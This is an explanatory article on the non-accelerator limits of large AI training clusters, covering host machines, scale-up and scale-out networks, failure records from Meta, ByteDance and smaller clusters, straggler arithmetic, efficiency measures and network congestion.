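# Storage, networking, host management and error correction as limits on large AI clusters

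## What does an AI cluster contain besides accelerators?

An AI cluster is a group of computers that work together to train or run AI models. The largest hold more than 100,000 accelerators, which are chips built for machine-learning arithmetic, mostly multiplying large matrices. Accelerators include NVIDIA's and AMD's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). People usually describe a cluster's size by its number of accelerators, but a training run also depends on ordinary computers that direct the accelerators, a network that connects them, storage that supplies training data and saves the run's progress, and methods for catching and correcting errors. If any of these is too slow or fails, expensive accelerators sit idle.

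The definition of an accelerator is partly a convention. Here, "accelerator" means the chip and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its package, which holds the numbers the chip is working on. It excludes links, host computers, disks, cooling and software. This definition affects any count of what stops training runs, because a faulty HBM stack counts as an accelerator failure but a faulty memory module in the host does not.

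### One training step

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Most large runs are synchronous, meaning every accelerator finishes a step before any starts the next. The AI developer Reflection trained its Beam language model this way on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the system in enough detail to follow a step through it.

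The step begins in the host (also called a node or server), the computer that holds a few accelerators and has its own processors, memory, disks, operating system and firmware. A common design has eight accelerators and two processors per host. The hosts described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an account of a family of open models, use this design and have about 1.6 TB of memory each. The host first loads a batch, the portion of training data for one step. Reflection copied its text, already converted to numbers, from cloud storage to a file system inside the cluster. Its loading software read ahead into a buffer of 500 items so the GPUs did not have to wait for the disks.

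The host's processor then launches small programs, called kernels, on the accelerators. It normally does so well ahead of time, so a very brief pause on the host does no harm, but a longer one leaves the accelerators idle. The accelerators run the batch forward through the model to get its predictions. They then work backward from the errors to compute the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the errors.

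A single accelerator has too little memory to hold a large model and would take far too long to train it, so engineers divide the work among many accelerators, usually in several ways at once. In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model, called a data-parallel replica, and trains it on its own share of the data. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds a run of consecutive layers and passes small portions of the batch to the next accelerator. In tensor parallelism, several accelerators split the matrices inside every layer and combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. Beam sends each piece of text through only a few specialised sub-networks ("experts"), so it also uses expert parallelism, which places the experts on different GPUs.

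Because of these divisions, the accelerators must exchange results constantly. An exchange that involves a whole group is called a collective operation. An all-reduce, for example, adds up the gradients from every member of the group and gives each member the sum. Once the replicas have the same gradients, the optimizer uses them to update the weights. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence at Meta, where a normal step takes about 20 seconds.

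A training run periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the training data, so that training can resume after a failure. Beam's pretraining run saved a 7.7 TB checkpoint every 250 steps. The data move from GPU memory to host memory, and a separate process on the host writes them to storage while the GPUs continue training.

### Fast links and the wider network

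Some of this traffic stays within a rack. A scale-up domain is a set of accelerators joined by very fast links within a server or, more recently, a whole rack. The scale-out network connects these domains through several switches and over links that carry many flows at once.

In the Beam cluster, the scale-up domain is a rack of 72 GPUs in 18 hosts. The run used 64 GPUs in each of 96 racks and kept the other two hosts in each rack as spares. NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, gives each GPU 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 1.8 terabytes in total. Between racks, each GPU has 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, an eighteenth as much. Two smaller clusters have a similar gap, the 504-GPU system in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) and the AMD system on which the start-up Zyphra trained a model, which Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues describe in *Training Foundation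 Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025).

| | *Beam Model Technical Report* | Lablup | Anthony and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | NVIDIA GB300 | NVIDIA B200 | AMD MI300X |
| Accelerators per host | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Scale-up domain | rack of 72 | server of 8 | server of 8 |
| Scale-up speed per accelerator, each way | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | about 450 GB/s |
| Scale-out speed per accelerator, each way | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
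| Shared storage | network file system, filled from cloud storage | 2 PiB network file system | dedicated storage node |

A transfer takes roughly a fixed start-up time plus the message size divided by the bandwidth. Moving one gigabyte takes about 1.1 milliseconds inside a Beam rack and 20 milliseconds between racks, plus the start-up time. For small messages, the start-up time accounts for most of the total. Reflection's engineers at first gathered statistics on the model's health with a separate collective for each one, which took about 15 seconds per step. Packing the statistics into a few large exchanges reduced the time to about one second.

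The gap in speed determines where engineers place each kind of parallelism. Tensor and expert parallelism move large volumes of data, so engineers keep them inside the scale-up domain where they can. Data and pipeline parallelism need less bandwidth and can cross the wider network. Latency also increases with distance. Salpekar and colleagues report that in Meta's network, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone as it does to travel within a rack, and 30 times as long to reach another building. Their design keeps each replica within one building, so only the gradient exchange between replicas crosses between buildings.

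Scale-up domains are growing, which moves some traffic off the scale-out network. They grew from 8 to 72 GPUs in about five years, and manufacturers plan for 1,152. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 already joins 384 accelerators. It also puts host processors and their memory on the same fast fabric (*Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation*, 2026).

In all three clusters in the table, each accelerator has its own network interface card (NIC), which connects it to the scale-out network. These NICs use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. RDMA can run over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, or over Ethernet (RoCE). Switches arranged in tiers forward the data. With today's fastest Ethernet switches, which have 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second, three tiers can connect 65,536 NICs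 at full speed, according to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026). A conventional network for 100,000 GPUs needs a fourth tier or some compromise on speed.

Longer links run over optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end that converts electrical signals to light and back. Sometimes a link drops and comes back, often within seconds, which is called a link flap. Storage traffic usually has its own network so that a burst of checkpoint data does not delay the gradients. Lablup goes further by physically separating compute, storage and management traffic.

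Errors can also corrupt data in memory or on network links. Memory chips store extra bits with the data, called an error-correcting code (ECC), which are used to find and repair flipped bits. Network links add extra symbols for forward error correction (FEC), so the receiver can repair errors without a second transmission. Neither method checks the arithmetic inside a processor. When faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error signal, the failure is called silent data corruption (SDC).

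### Why one slow part delays all the others

A straggler is a machine that still works but runs slower than the rest. In an all-reduce, no accelerator can get the final sum until every accelerator has contributed, so the slowest one determines how long the operation takes. If one GPU in a tensor-parallel group lags, its pipeline stage runs late, the other stages of that replica sit idle, and all the other replicas wait at the gradient exchange.

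Suppose that each of N workers is late in a given step with probability p, independently of the others. All of them are on time with probability (1 − p)^N, so the step is late with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.0001 and each step takes 20 seconds, a given worker is late about once every 2.3 days, which few operators would notice. With 100 workers, 1% of steps are late. With 10,000 workers, about 63% are late, and with 100,000, nearly all of them are. If a late worker delays its step by two seconds, the run with 10,000 workers is about 6% slower.

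The same arithmetic applies to web services. In an example from Dean and Barroso's *The Tail at Scale* (2013), each server is slow to answer one request in 100, so a request that needs 100 servers is slow 63% of the time. (The figure is the same because N equals 1/p in both cases, which makes the formula approximately 1 − 1/e.) A search engine can send a second copy of a request to another server, or return a result without the last few answers, but synchronous training lacks these options. Leaving late gradients out of a training step changes the training itself, and few developers do it, for fear of making the model less accurate, according to *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

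Even healthy, identical GPUs spend time waiting for each other. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) timed about 300,000 collectives on servers with four or eight GPUs. The GPUs reached the same collective hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart, and in an eight-GPU server the wait could take up nearly 40% of tensor-parallel communication time. Most of the delay, 78%, came from small differences in how long the same matrix multiplications took on different GPUs. The slowest GPU changed from one collective to the next, so there was no single faulty GPU to replace. Faster links would not have shortened the wait either. Fixing all GPUs at the same clock frequency reduced the delay but slowed training by up to 14%. In the paper's model, the wait grows at least logarithmically with the number of GPUs.

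Lin and colleagues took 3,079 ByteDance pretraining jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how fast they would have run without stragglers. They found that 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than in the simulation. Larger jobs were not slowed more, although they would have been if the delays were random and independent. Faulty machines were a minor cause. Many of the delays came from pipeline stages with unequal amounts of work, from texts of unequal length, and from pauses in which the host's Python software freed unused memory. An uneven division of work slows most steps of a job whatever its size, so the formula is a poor guide to such delays, though it is a fair guide to rare random ones.

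The memory pauses have a simple fix. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection turned off the automatic routine that causes them and ran it on all hosts at the same time every 50 steps. The pauses then coincide instead of each delaying a different step.

### Three measures of lost work

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of the accelerators' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the model's own calculations. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for training systems, uses the usual formula, which divides the model's operations per second by the combined peak operations per second of all accelerators. MFU falls when stragglers, a congested network or inefficient kernels slow a running job.

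Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average running time between interruptions. If N identical parts fail independently and any one failure stops the run, the MTBF of the whole is one part's MTBF divided by N. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the MTBF of most commodity GPUs at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or nine to eleven years. A run on 10,000 such GPUs would stop every eight to ten hours on average, even if the hosts, disks and network never failed.

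Effective training time is the share of clock time in which a run makes progress that it keeps. Papers often call it the effective training time ratio (ETTR). *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) writes it as

1 − (start-up time + number of failures × recovery time) / total time,

where recovery time includes repeating the work since the last checkpoint. Two clusters that each fail once in ten hours have the same failure rate. If one loses six minutes per failure and the other an hour, their effective training times are 99% and 90%, leaving start-up aside. Effective training time in turn reveals nothing about speed. ByteDance reached up to 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, as Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report, but a job can make steady progress all day at a low MFU.

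The Beam run shows how the losses combine. It recovered 103 times in 20.2 days, about once every 4.7 hours. Effective training time, which Reflection calls goodput, was 77% of the full 21.9 days, which include 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. MFU averaged 18%. Multiplying the two suggests that about 14% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic over those three weeks went into the finished model. After each restart, the run typically needed 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal rate. Without this slow warm-up, MFU would have been 21%. Reflection counts this loss in MFU, although interruptions caused it.

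Other papers define these measures differently. *FFTrainer* counts downtime as lost MFU. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) includes queue time in ETTR and uses "goodput" only for the output of a whole cluster. Percentages from different papers are therefore comparable only when the definitions match. All three measures also fail to reflect silent data corruption until someone discovers it, because a GPU that computes wrong results at full speed raises MFU and effective training time as much as one that computes correct results.

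## How often do large clusters fail, and which parts fail?

Published records of training runs imply roughly one to seven interruptions a day per thousand eight-GPU servers, so a run on 16,000 GPUs stops every few hours. The records are less consistent about which parts cause the interruptions, because engineers counted different events and monitored different equipment. In the later and larger of Meta's two records, definite accelerator faults account for about a third of interruptions, half their share in the earlier one.

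### Meta's two records

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of pretraining for Llama 3 405B, a language model Meta released that year. The job ran on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, eight to a server, and stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 47 were for planned work, such as firmware upgrades or changes to the dataset, and 419 were unexpected, about one every 3.1 hours. Effective training time still exceeded 90%, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

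Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, HBM 72, software bugs 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned host maintenance 32. Among ordinary computer parts, solid-state drives (SSDs) caused only three interruptions, host processors two and host memory two. The paper gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but this is probably wrong, because 148 out of 419 is 35% and the counts in all 18 rows add up to 419. Going by the counts, GPU faults of every kind make up 64% of the interruptions, while the paper states 58.7%.

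Salpekar and colleagues report that a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, or one every 2.6 hours. They classify 678 of the interruptions, which at that rate represent about ten weeks of training. The job's effective training time was 95–97%. The Llama 3 run had 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so the later job's rate per server was about 40% lower.

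The table below groups both sets of interruptions by where the fault occurred. The first row includes HBM as part of the accelerator, as before.

| Location of the fault | Llama 3 run, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator package | 262 (63%) | 214 (32%) |
| Other identified parts, and software bugs | 112 (27%) | 118 (17%) |
| Host maintenance, operating-system faults, reboots | 32 (8%) | 119 (18%) |
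| Unclear | 13 (3%) | 227 (33%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

In the later job, the accelerator row consists of 155 HBM faults, 50 compute faults, eight faults in SRAM (the small, fast memory on the chip) and one thermal fault. The "unclear" row is larger, and most of it comes from two headings.

The heading "PCIe device" accounts for 122 interruptions. PCIe is the bus inside a host that connects the processor to the GPUs, NICs and SSDs, so the heading could cover any of them. Salpekar and colleagues mention SSDs that a firmware bug had locked into read-only mode and GPUs that reported data errors, but they don't say how many of the 122 interruptions each caused.

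The other is communication timeouts, with 61. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations, has a watchdog that raises an error when an operation takes too long. A broken cable, a broken GPU or a bug that keeps one process from joining the operation can all trigger it. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at ByteDance in which one GPU became defective and every GPU in the job got stuck in network communication at almost the same moment. No machine reported an error, and the job failed ten minutes later when the timeout expired, so the only immediate evidence pointed to the network. Engineers had to run a test model on several machines for more than six hours to reproduce the fault.

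The remaining unclear interruptions are 37 numerical errors and silent data corruptions, which Meta traced to seven hosts, and seven interruptions of unknown cause. Accelerators would account for 65% of the later job's interruptions if they caused all the unclear ones, and 32% if they caused none. Some of the operating-system faults and reboots may also have started in hardware, since Salpekar and colleagues could not always tell where they began. The share of interruptions that began outside the accelerators is therefore between about a third and two thirds.

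Shares can also mislead about trends. HBM's share of interruptions rose from 17% to 23%, making it the leading cause, but only because other faults fell faster overall. HBM interruptions per 1,000 servers per day fell from about 0.65 to 0.53. Interruptions from switches and cables fell from 0.32 to 0.12, while those listed under SSDs rose from 0.03 to 0.10, although the Llama 3 figure of 0.03 rests on only three events. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the large drop in compute faults to fixes for specific problems and to aggressive removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Relabelling may account for part of the drop, because a GPU that Meta once listed as "faulty" could now appear under "PCIe device".

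### ByteDance and two smaller clusters

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published two breakdowns that look quite different from Meta's and from each other. Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Minder*, classified faults from seven months of 2023. A training task met two faults a day on average, and tasks on more machines met more. The largest tasks used over 10,000 GPUs. The main categories were:

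| Fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Memory errors detected by ECC | 38.9% |
| Failed CUDA calls (CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs) | 14.6% |
| Other GPU execution errors | 7.7% |
| PCIe links running below their normal speed | 6.6% |
| Unreachable machines | 6.0% |
| NICs that the operating system no longer recognised | 5.7% |
| Errors in the distributed file system (HDFS) | 5.7% |
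| GPUs that dropped out of the host | 2.0% |
| NVLink errors | 1.7% |
| Optical cable errors | 0.9% |
| Others | 10.3% |

Memory errors and lost GPUs, the clearest accelerator faults, come to 41%.

Wan and colleagues studied far more jobs, 778,135 over three months, and recorded about 55,000 incidents. CUDA errors were the most common, at 36.1%. Manual restarts to change code or data made up another 17.3%, and jobs that hung without an error message made up 9.9%. Hosts that ran short of processor time, memory or disk space accounted for 26%. The categories clearly about GPU hardware, "GPU memory error" and "GPU unavailable", add up to only 0.5%.

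The incident counts may understate how often ByteDance's GPUs break, because Wan and colleagues sorted incidents by symptom, and a CUDA error can come from a damaged chip or a programming mistake. They also give a smaller sample from one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. It includes 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it has no right to. Users' own code caused 41 of these and infrastructure caused 21. Infrastructure also caused 21 of the 26 hung jobs.

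The two smaller records contain few events, but the engineers could look at each one. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 504-GPU cluster in Korea. There were five NVLink errors, two memory errors, two GPUs that dropped off the bus, one GPU execution error and two unreachable machines. The other five were problems such as degraded performance.

*SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a Japanese cluster of about 800 H100 GPUs that had 21 faults in the first three months of 2025. GPUs caused nine of the faults, switches in the main network caused five, and the links and switches that connect GPUs inside a server caused four.

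### Why the records disagree

The figures disagree partly because they count different events. Wan and colleagues cite the Llama 3 run as having a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure is the run's 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones and software bugs. Counting only the 419 unexpected interruptions gives one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, or one about every 4 hours.

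The Korean cluster has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Besides the 17 events, Lablup counts 21 node failures in 14 periods of downtime, because several nodes sometimes failed in the same period. The number of downtime periods matters most for a synchronous job, since two simultaneous failures stop it only once, while the number of node failures is more useful for ordering spare parts.

Some faults never stop a job, so they do not appear in tables of interruptions. *Minder* (Deng et al.) describes an incident in which a PCIe link in one of 128 machines lost more than a third of its speed. Data backed up in that machine's NIC, the congestion spread, and network throughput fell on every machine. The job ran slowly for 40 minutes but did not crash. ByteDance's 2023 breakdown has a category for such slow links, while Meta's tables list only interruptions.

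Small, short experiments also fail for different reasons from long pretraining runs, and a company-wide count includes many of them. On the Japanese cluster, 77% of jobs used a single server. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but only 0.3% of the GPU time, mostly because they failed soon after starting. The 0.3% figure somewhat understates the damage from hardware faults, because users cancelled some of the affected jobs before the scheduler could mark them as failed. ByteDance's three-month count probably has a similar mix of jobs, which would explain why full disks and exhausted memory are so prominent. Teams are likely to have found such mistakes in smaller tests before they occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks.

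The breakdowns also depend on what each operator could detect. Lablup relied mainly on XID codes, the numbered error reports of NVIDIA's GPU driver. The driver doesn't monitor NICs or optical cables, and a PCIe link that slows down produces no code, so we can learn almost nothing from Lablup's breakdown about how often such parts fail. The operators of the Japanese cluster combined user reports with monitoring alerts, and engineers checked each one. They could detect switch faults this way, and found several. The two breakdowns are therefore poor evidence that the switches in the Japanese cluster are less reliable than those in the Korean one.

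Better monitoring can make a cluster look less reliable. Kokolis and colleagues, who studied two Meta research clusters built from older A100 GPUs, point out that new health checks raise the number of recorded failures because they expose faults that earlier checks missed.

Failure rates also depend on the equipment's age. Of the 21 faults on the Japanese cluster, 13 occurred in January (the first month of full operation), five in February and three in March. Faulty parts often fail early, and operators then repair or replace them. A failure record from a cluster's first weeks will therefore look worse than one from its second year, and early failures recur with each new generation of accelerators.

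### How the time between failures shrinks with size

Kokolis and colleagues extrapolate from their research clusters using the rule given earlier, that MTBF is inversely proportional to cluster size. They project an MTBF of 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and 0.23 hours, about 14 minutes, for one on 131,072.

The next table uses the same rule to compare runs of different sizes. The middle columns give each run's recorded figures, and the last column applies its rate per GPU to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The ByteDance rows exclude manual restarts and cover two pretraining jobs that Wan and colleagues describe. One job trained a mixture-of-experts model, like Beam, and the other trained a dense model, which uses all its weights for every piece of text. The Beam row counts every recovery in the run described in the previous section, whatever the cause. Beam's hosts have four GPUs each, so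 its rate is per pair of hosts.

| Record | GPUs | Events | Hours between events | Events per 1,000 eight-GPU servers per day | Implied minutes between events at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 155 | 14 | 1.4 | 80 |
| Meta, later job | 32,000 | 678 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 50 |
| Japanese cluster | about 800 | 21 | 103 | 2.3 | 49 |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 94 | 8 | 2.6 | 44 |
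| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 30 |
| Korean cluster | 504 | 17 | 78 | 4.9 | 23 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 103 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 17 |

Events are days apart on the small clusters and hours apart on the large ones. But the rate per server varies almost fivefold and does not rise or fall steadily with size. ByteDance's two jobs ran on a 9,600-GPU cluster of the same generation, yet one had nearly twice the rate of the other. Wan and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts training involves many custom optimisations, which make code problems more likely. Between Meta's two runs, the number of GPUs roughly doubled. At a constant rate per server, the time between interruptions would have fallen from 3.1 hours to about 1.6, but it fell only to 2.6 because the servers had become more reliable.

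The rule's assumptions are also only partly true. Servers are not equally reliable, as Meta's seven hosts with 37 numerical errors show, and removing the worst ones lowers the failure rate for the whole cluster. Failures are not always independent either, since a single switch can cut off many servers at once. Wan and colleagues allow for a switch failure that takes out 32 machines, although they treat it as very rare. Extrapolating from a few thousand servers to more than 12,000 assumes that these patterns don't change with cluster size.

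Salpekar and colleagues give the best-known figure for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, one failure every 18 minutes, but it does not match their own rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. On 12,500 servers, that rate gives 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. One every 18 minutes would require a rate of 6.4, nearly three times as high. They do not explain the difference. In the introduction they call the 18 minutes an estimate from "our studies", and in a later section they attribute it to "our production data", but they do not give the data in either place. The experiment on 98,000 GPUs cannot show which figure is right, because it was short and the engineers caused the failure themselves to test the recovery.

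One possible source is the older Meta study, in which Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on one research cluster and 2.34 on the other. For 100,000 GPUs, the higher rate means one failure about every 18 minutes, and the lower rate one every 49 minutes. But Salpekar and colleagues do not cite that study, so the match could be a coincidence. Alternatively, Meta's first jobs at this scale may have failed more often per server than the 32,000-GPU job, as the early months on the Japanese cluster would suggest. Lablup cites a separate estimate of about 30 minutes, which agrees with the Llama 3 rate.

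Based on the published counts, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could plausibly have a failure every 17 to 80 minutes or so, and 50 minutes is the best-supported figure for a mature Meta cluster. Salpekar and colleagues found that a conventional restart can take ten minutes at this scale. If every failure stops the whole job for that long, a failure every 18 minutes leaves 44% of the time for training, and a failure every 50 minutes leaves 80%, not counting time spent repeating lost work.

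## Why can the network slow a training run?

Accelerators often have to wait for data from each other, so a run can lose time even if it never fails. Engineers can calculate part of the wait in advance from the amount of data and the speed of the links. The rest comes from congestion, which depends on the routes the data take and what other traffic shares them. Measured losses vary widely. In one case, repairing degraded paths shortened each training step by about 3%, while congestion on a busy shared cluster delayed large jobs by about a third.

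### How a ring all-reduce works

The simplest way to add up gradients would be to send them all to one accelerator, but its link would then have to carry everyone's data. A ring all-reduce spreads the load evenly. Suppose N accelerators form a ring, each with a message of S bytes, and each divides its message into N equal chunks. The operation has two phases:

1. **Reduce-scatter.** In each step, every accelerator sends one chunk to the next member of the ring, which adds it to its own copy of that chunk and passes on the result in the following step. After N − 1 steps, each accelerator holds one chunk that is the sum of all N copies.
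2. **All-gather.** The accelerators pass the finished chunks around the ring. After another N − 1 steps, every accelerator has all of them.

Each accelerator therefore sends 2(N − 1) chunks of S/N bytes, or

2(N − 1)/N × S

bytes in total. With 500 MB of gradients and 16 accelerators, this comes to 937.5 MB. A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB per second, so the all-reduce takes at least 18.75 milliseconds. Real links deliver somewhat less. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), an account of the hardware behind a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, counts on 40 GB per second from such a link, which would give about 23 milliseconds.

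The traffic per accelerator never exceeds 2S, but the number of steps grows with the size of the ring, and each step has a start-up delay. If the delay is 5.6 microseconds, the 30 steps of a 16-member ring add less than 0.2 milliseconds, while the 1,998 steps of a 1,000-member ring add 11 milliseconds to a transfer that otherwise takes 20 milliseconds. Communication libraries therefore also offer tree-shaped all-reduces, in which the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of N.

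### When computation can hide the exchange

A 19-millisecond all-reduce can delay training by much less than 19 milliseconds, because most of it can overlap with computation. In the backward pass, accelerators compute the gradients of the last layers first and can exchange them while working on earlier layers. If the remaining computation takes 30 milliseconds, nearly all of the exchange happens during that time, and only the final batch of gradients is exchanged afterwards. An accelerator three times as fast would finish computing in 10 milliseconds and then wait 9 more for the network, so this part of the step would become only about 1.6 times as fast.

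Some exchanges are much harder to hide behind computation than others. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the communication software that Meta built for its Llama 4 models. Tensor parallelism often can't hide any of its communication, because the next calculation needs the result. Pipeline and expert parallelism hide part of theirs. Data parallelism moves large volumes of data but usually hides the transfers well, which is another reason engineers let it use the slower, more distant links.

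Hiding communication also uses GPU capacity. During DeepSeek's training, up to 20 of each GPU's multiprocessors, which do its arithmetic, were moving data. DeepSeek reduced the traffic by changing the model. Each token (a word or part of a word) goes to eight experts, which could be on eight different hosts. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four hosts and sent it only once to each host, where NVLink passed it on to the right GPUs. This halved the worst-case traffic between hosts.

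In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) measured exposed communication, meaning communication that doesn't overlap with computation, on systems from a single server to supercomputers. Within a server of eight A100 GPUs, it took less than about 10% of the running time. On supercomputers, it generally took 30–50% in jobs that combined data and pipeline parallelism, and often more than 70% in larger jobs with plain data parallelism. With fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), it stayed below 10%. FSDP divides the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the accelerators and gathers each layer's weights shortly before they are needed, which leaves plenty of computation to overlap with the communication.

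These percentages probably overstate the losses in real training. The benchmark replaced computation with timed pauses based on each chip's theoretical peak speed. On one server, an ordinary PyTorch version of the same job took about 2.5 times as long, and slower computation lets more of the communication happen while the chips are still computing. The combined jobs also didn't overlap their gradient exchanges with computation, which production software can often do.

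### Layers of switches

No switch has enough ports for thousands of accelerators, so engineers arrange switches in tiers, a design called a Clos network or fat tree. In Araujo and colleagues' three-tier example, each bottom switch has 64 ports, 32 connected to NICs and 32 to second-tier switches. Thirty-two bottom switches form a pod of 1,024 NICs, and the top tier joins 64 pods. Data for a distant NIC travel up to a switch that can reach it and then down, passing through at most five switches. A fourth tier raises the maximum to seven.

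Extra tiers are expensive. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* estimates that a network costs $4,390 per connected NIC with two tiers and $7,500 with three. Many operators save money by oversubscribing the network, which means giving the upper tiers less capacity than the accelerators below them could fill. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, wrote that nobody built GPU clusters of that size with full bandwidth throughout, and that companies instead built "islands" with full bandwidth inside and less between them. More recently, Araujo and colleagues showed that splitting each NIC into eight slower ports lets two tiers connect 131,072 GPUs at full bandwidth.

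Engineers can also change the all-reduce to send less data between islands. Each island first runs a reduce-scatter, which leaves every accelerator with a small part of the island's summed gradients. Each accelerator then exchanges only that part with its counterparts on other islands, and a final all-gather distributes the result within each island. With 1,000 accelerators per island, each one sends about a thousandth as much data between islands as it would if it exchanged the full gradients.

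Meta's network for more than 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings. Within a building, rack switches connect the GPUs in each rack, a second tier joins racks into zones, and a third joins the zones. Direct links between the third-tier switches connect every pair of buildings. Si and colleagues put the oversubscription between zones at 1:2.8, compared with 1:7 in the network used for Llama 3. The ratio between buildings is also 1:2.8.

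If every GPU in a zone sends data to other zones at once, each gets about 36% of its NIC's speed. The 19-millisecond all-reduce would take 53 milliseconds if its members were all in different zones and the other GPUs were running similar exchanges. With 1:7 oversubscription, it would take 131 milliseconds.

Latency also grows with distance. It is 7 times the in-rack figure within a zone, 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. Si and colleagues attribute this mainly to delays in the switches and longer cables. To keep a distant link busy, a sender must have more data in transit. At 50 GB per second, a delay of 3 microseconds requires 150 KB in transit, and a delay 30 times as long requires 4.5 MB. Sending much more than that fills the queues in the switches. Meta's software, which manages this balance and includes other improvements, shortened Llama 4's training steps by up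 to 12% compared with NVIDIA's standard library.

### How congestion arises

A Clos network offers many equally short paths, but conventional RoCE uses only one for each connection. Switches compute a number from the addresses in each packet and use it to choose a link, so all packets of a connection take the same route and arrive in order. This method, equal-cost multi-path routing (ECMP), works well with thousands of small connections because their traffic averages out across the links. Training has fewer, much larger connections, and several can end up on the same link while other links are idle. If 32 connections choose among 32 links at random, on average about 36% of the links get no traffic, and the busiest link usually gets three or four connections.

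Araujo and colleagues tested a ring all-reduce on 64 GPUs. For large messages, RoCE with one connection per transfer generally reached only half the possible speed. Splitting each transfer over several connections helped, but using more than eight added little. A newer multi-path transport, which spread one connection's packets over 256 paths, outperformed RoCE with 16 connections.

More paths don't help when many senders transmit to one receiver at the same time, a pattern called incast. If seven accelerators send to an eighth over 400 Gb/s links, each gets only 57 Gb/s of the receiver's link, and the excess data que ​ues in the last switch. Expert parallelism can cause incast when many tokens are routed to experts on the same accelerator.

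On most networks, a switch with a full queue drops packets. Conventional RoCE performs badly when packets are lost, and a loss of 1% made it practically unusable in Araujo and colleagues' all-reduce test. Operators therefore use priority flow control (PFC), in which a switch with a nearly full queue signals the device before it to stop sending. The pause blocks all traffic of the same priority on that link, including data for idle accelerators. The paused device may then fill up and send pause signals too, which spreads the congestion. The slow PCIe link that reduced network throughput on all 128 machines of a ByteDance job fits this pattern.

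A control scheme called DCQCN makes pauses rarer. Switches mark packets when their queues start to grow, and senders slow down when they learn of the marks. Araujo and colleagues tested it on 16 servers by sending data from seven servers to one while an unrelated connection ran to an idle server in the same rack. The unrelated connection still lost about 25% of its speed. With eight connections per transfer, the average loss was smaller, but the speed fell by 75% in some one-second intervals. Such dips can matter more than the average in synchronous training.

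DCQCN is also hard to configure because the best settings depend on the traffic. Meta tried it and then moved congestion management into its collective library, according to *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024).

### InfiniBand compared with RoCE

InfiniBand, the main alternative to RoCE, has lower latency, but it costs more and its switches have fewer ports. The latencies and port counts below come from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* and apply to 400 Gb/s equipment. The network sizes follow from the port counts.

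| | InfiniBand | Conventional RoCE |
|---|---|---|
| Latency of a 64-byte message, one switch | 2.8 µs | 3.6 µs |
| Latency of a 64-byte message, several switches | 3.7 µs | 5.6 µs |
| Typical ports per switch | 64 | 128 |
| Largest two-tier network at full bandwidth | 2,048 NICs | 8,192 NICs |
| Hardware cost | higher | lower |
| Protection against full queues | sender waits until the next device has space | pause signals |

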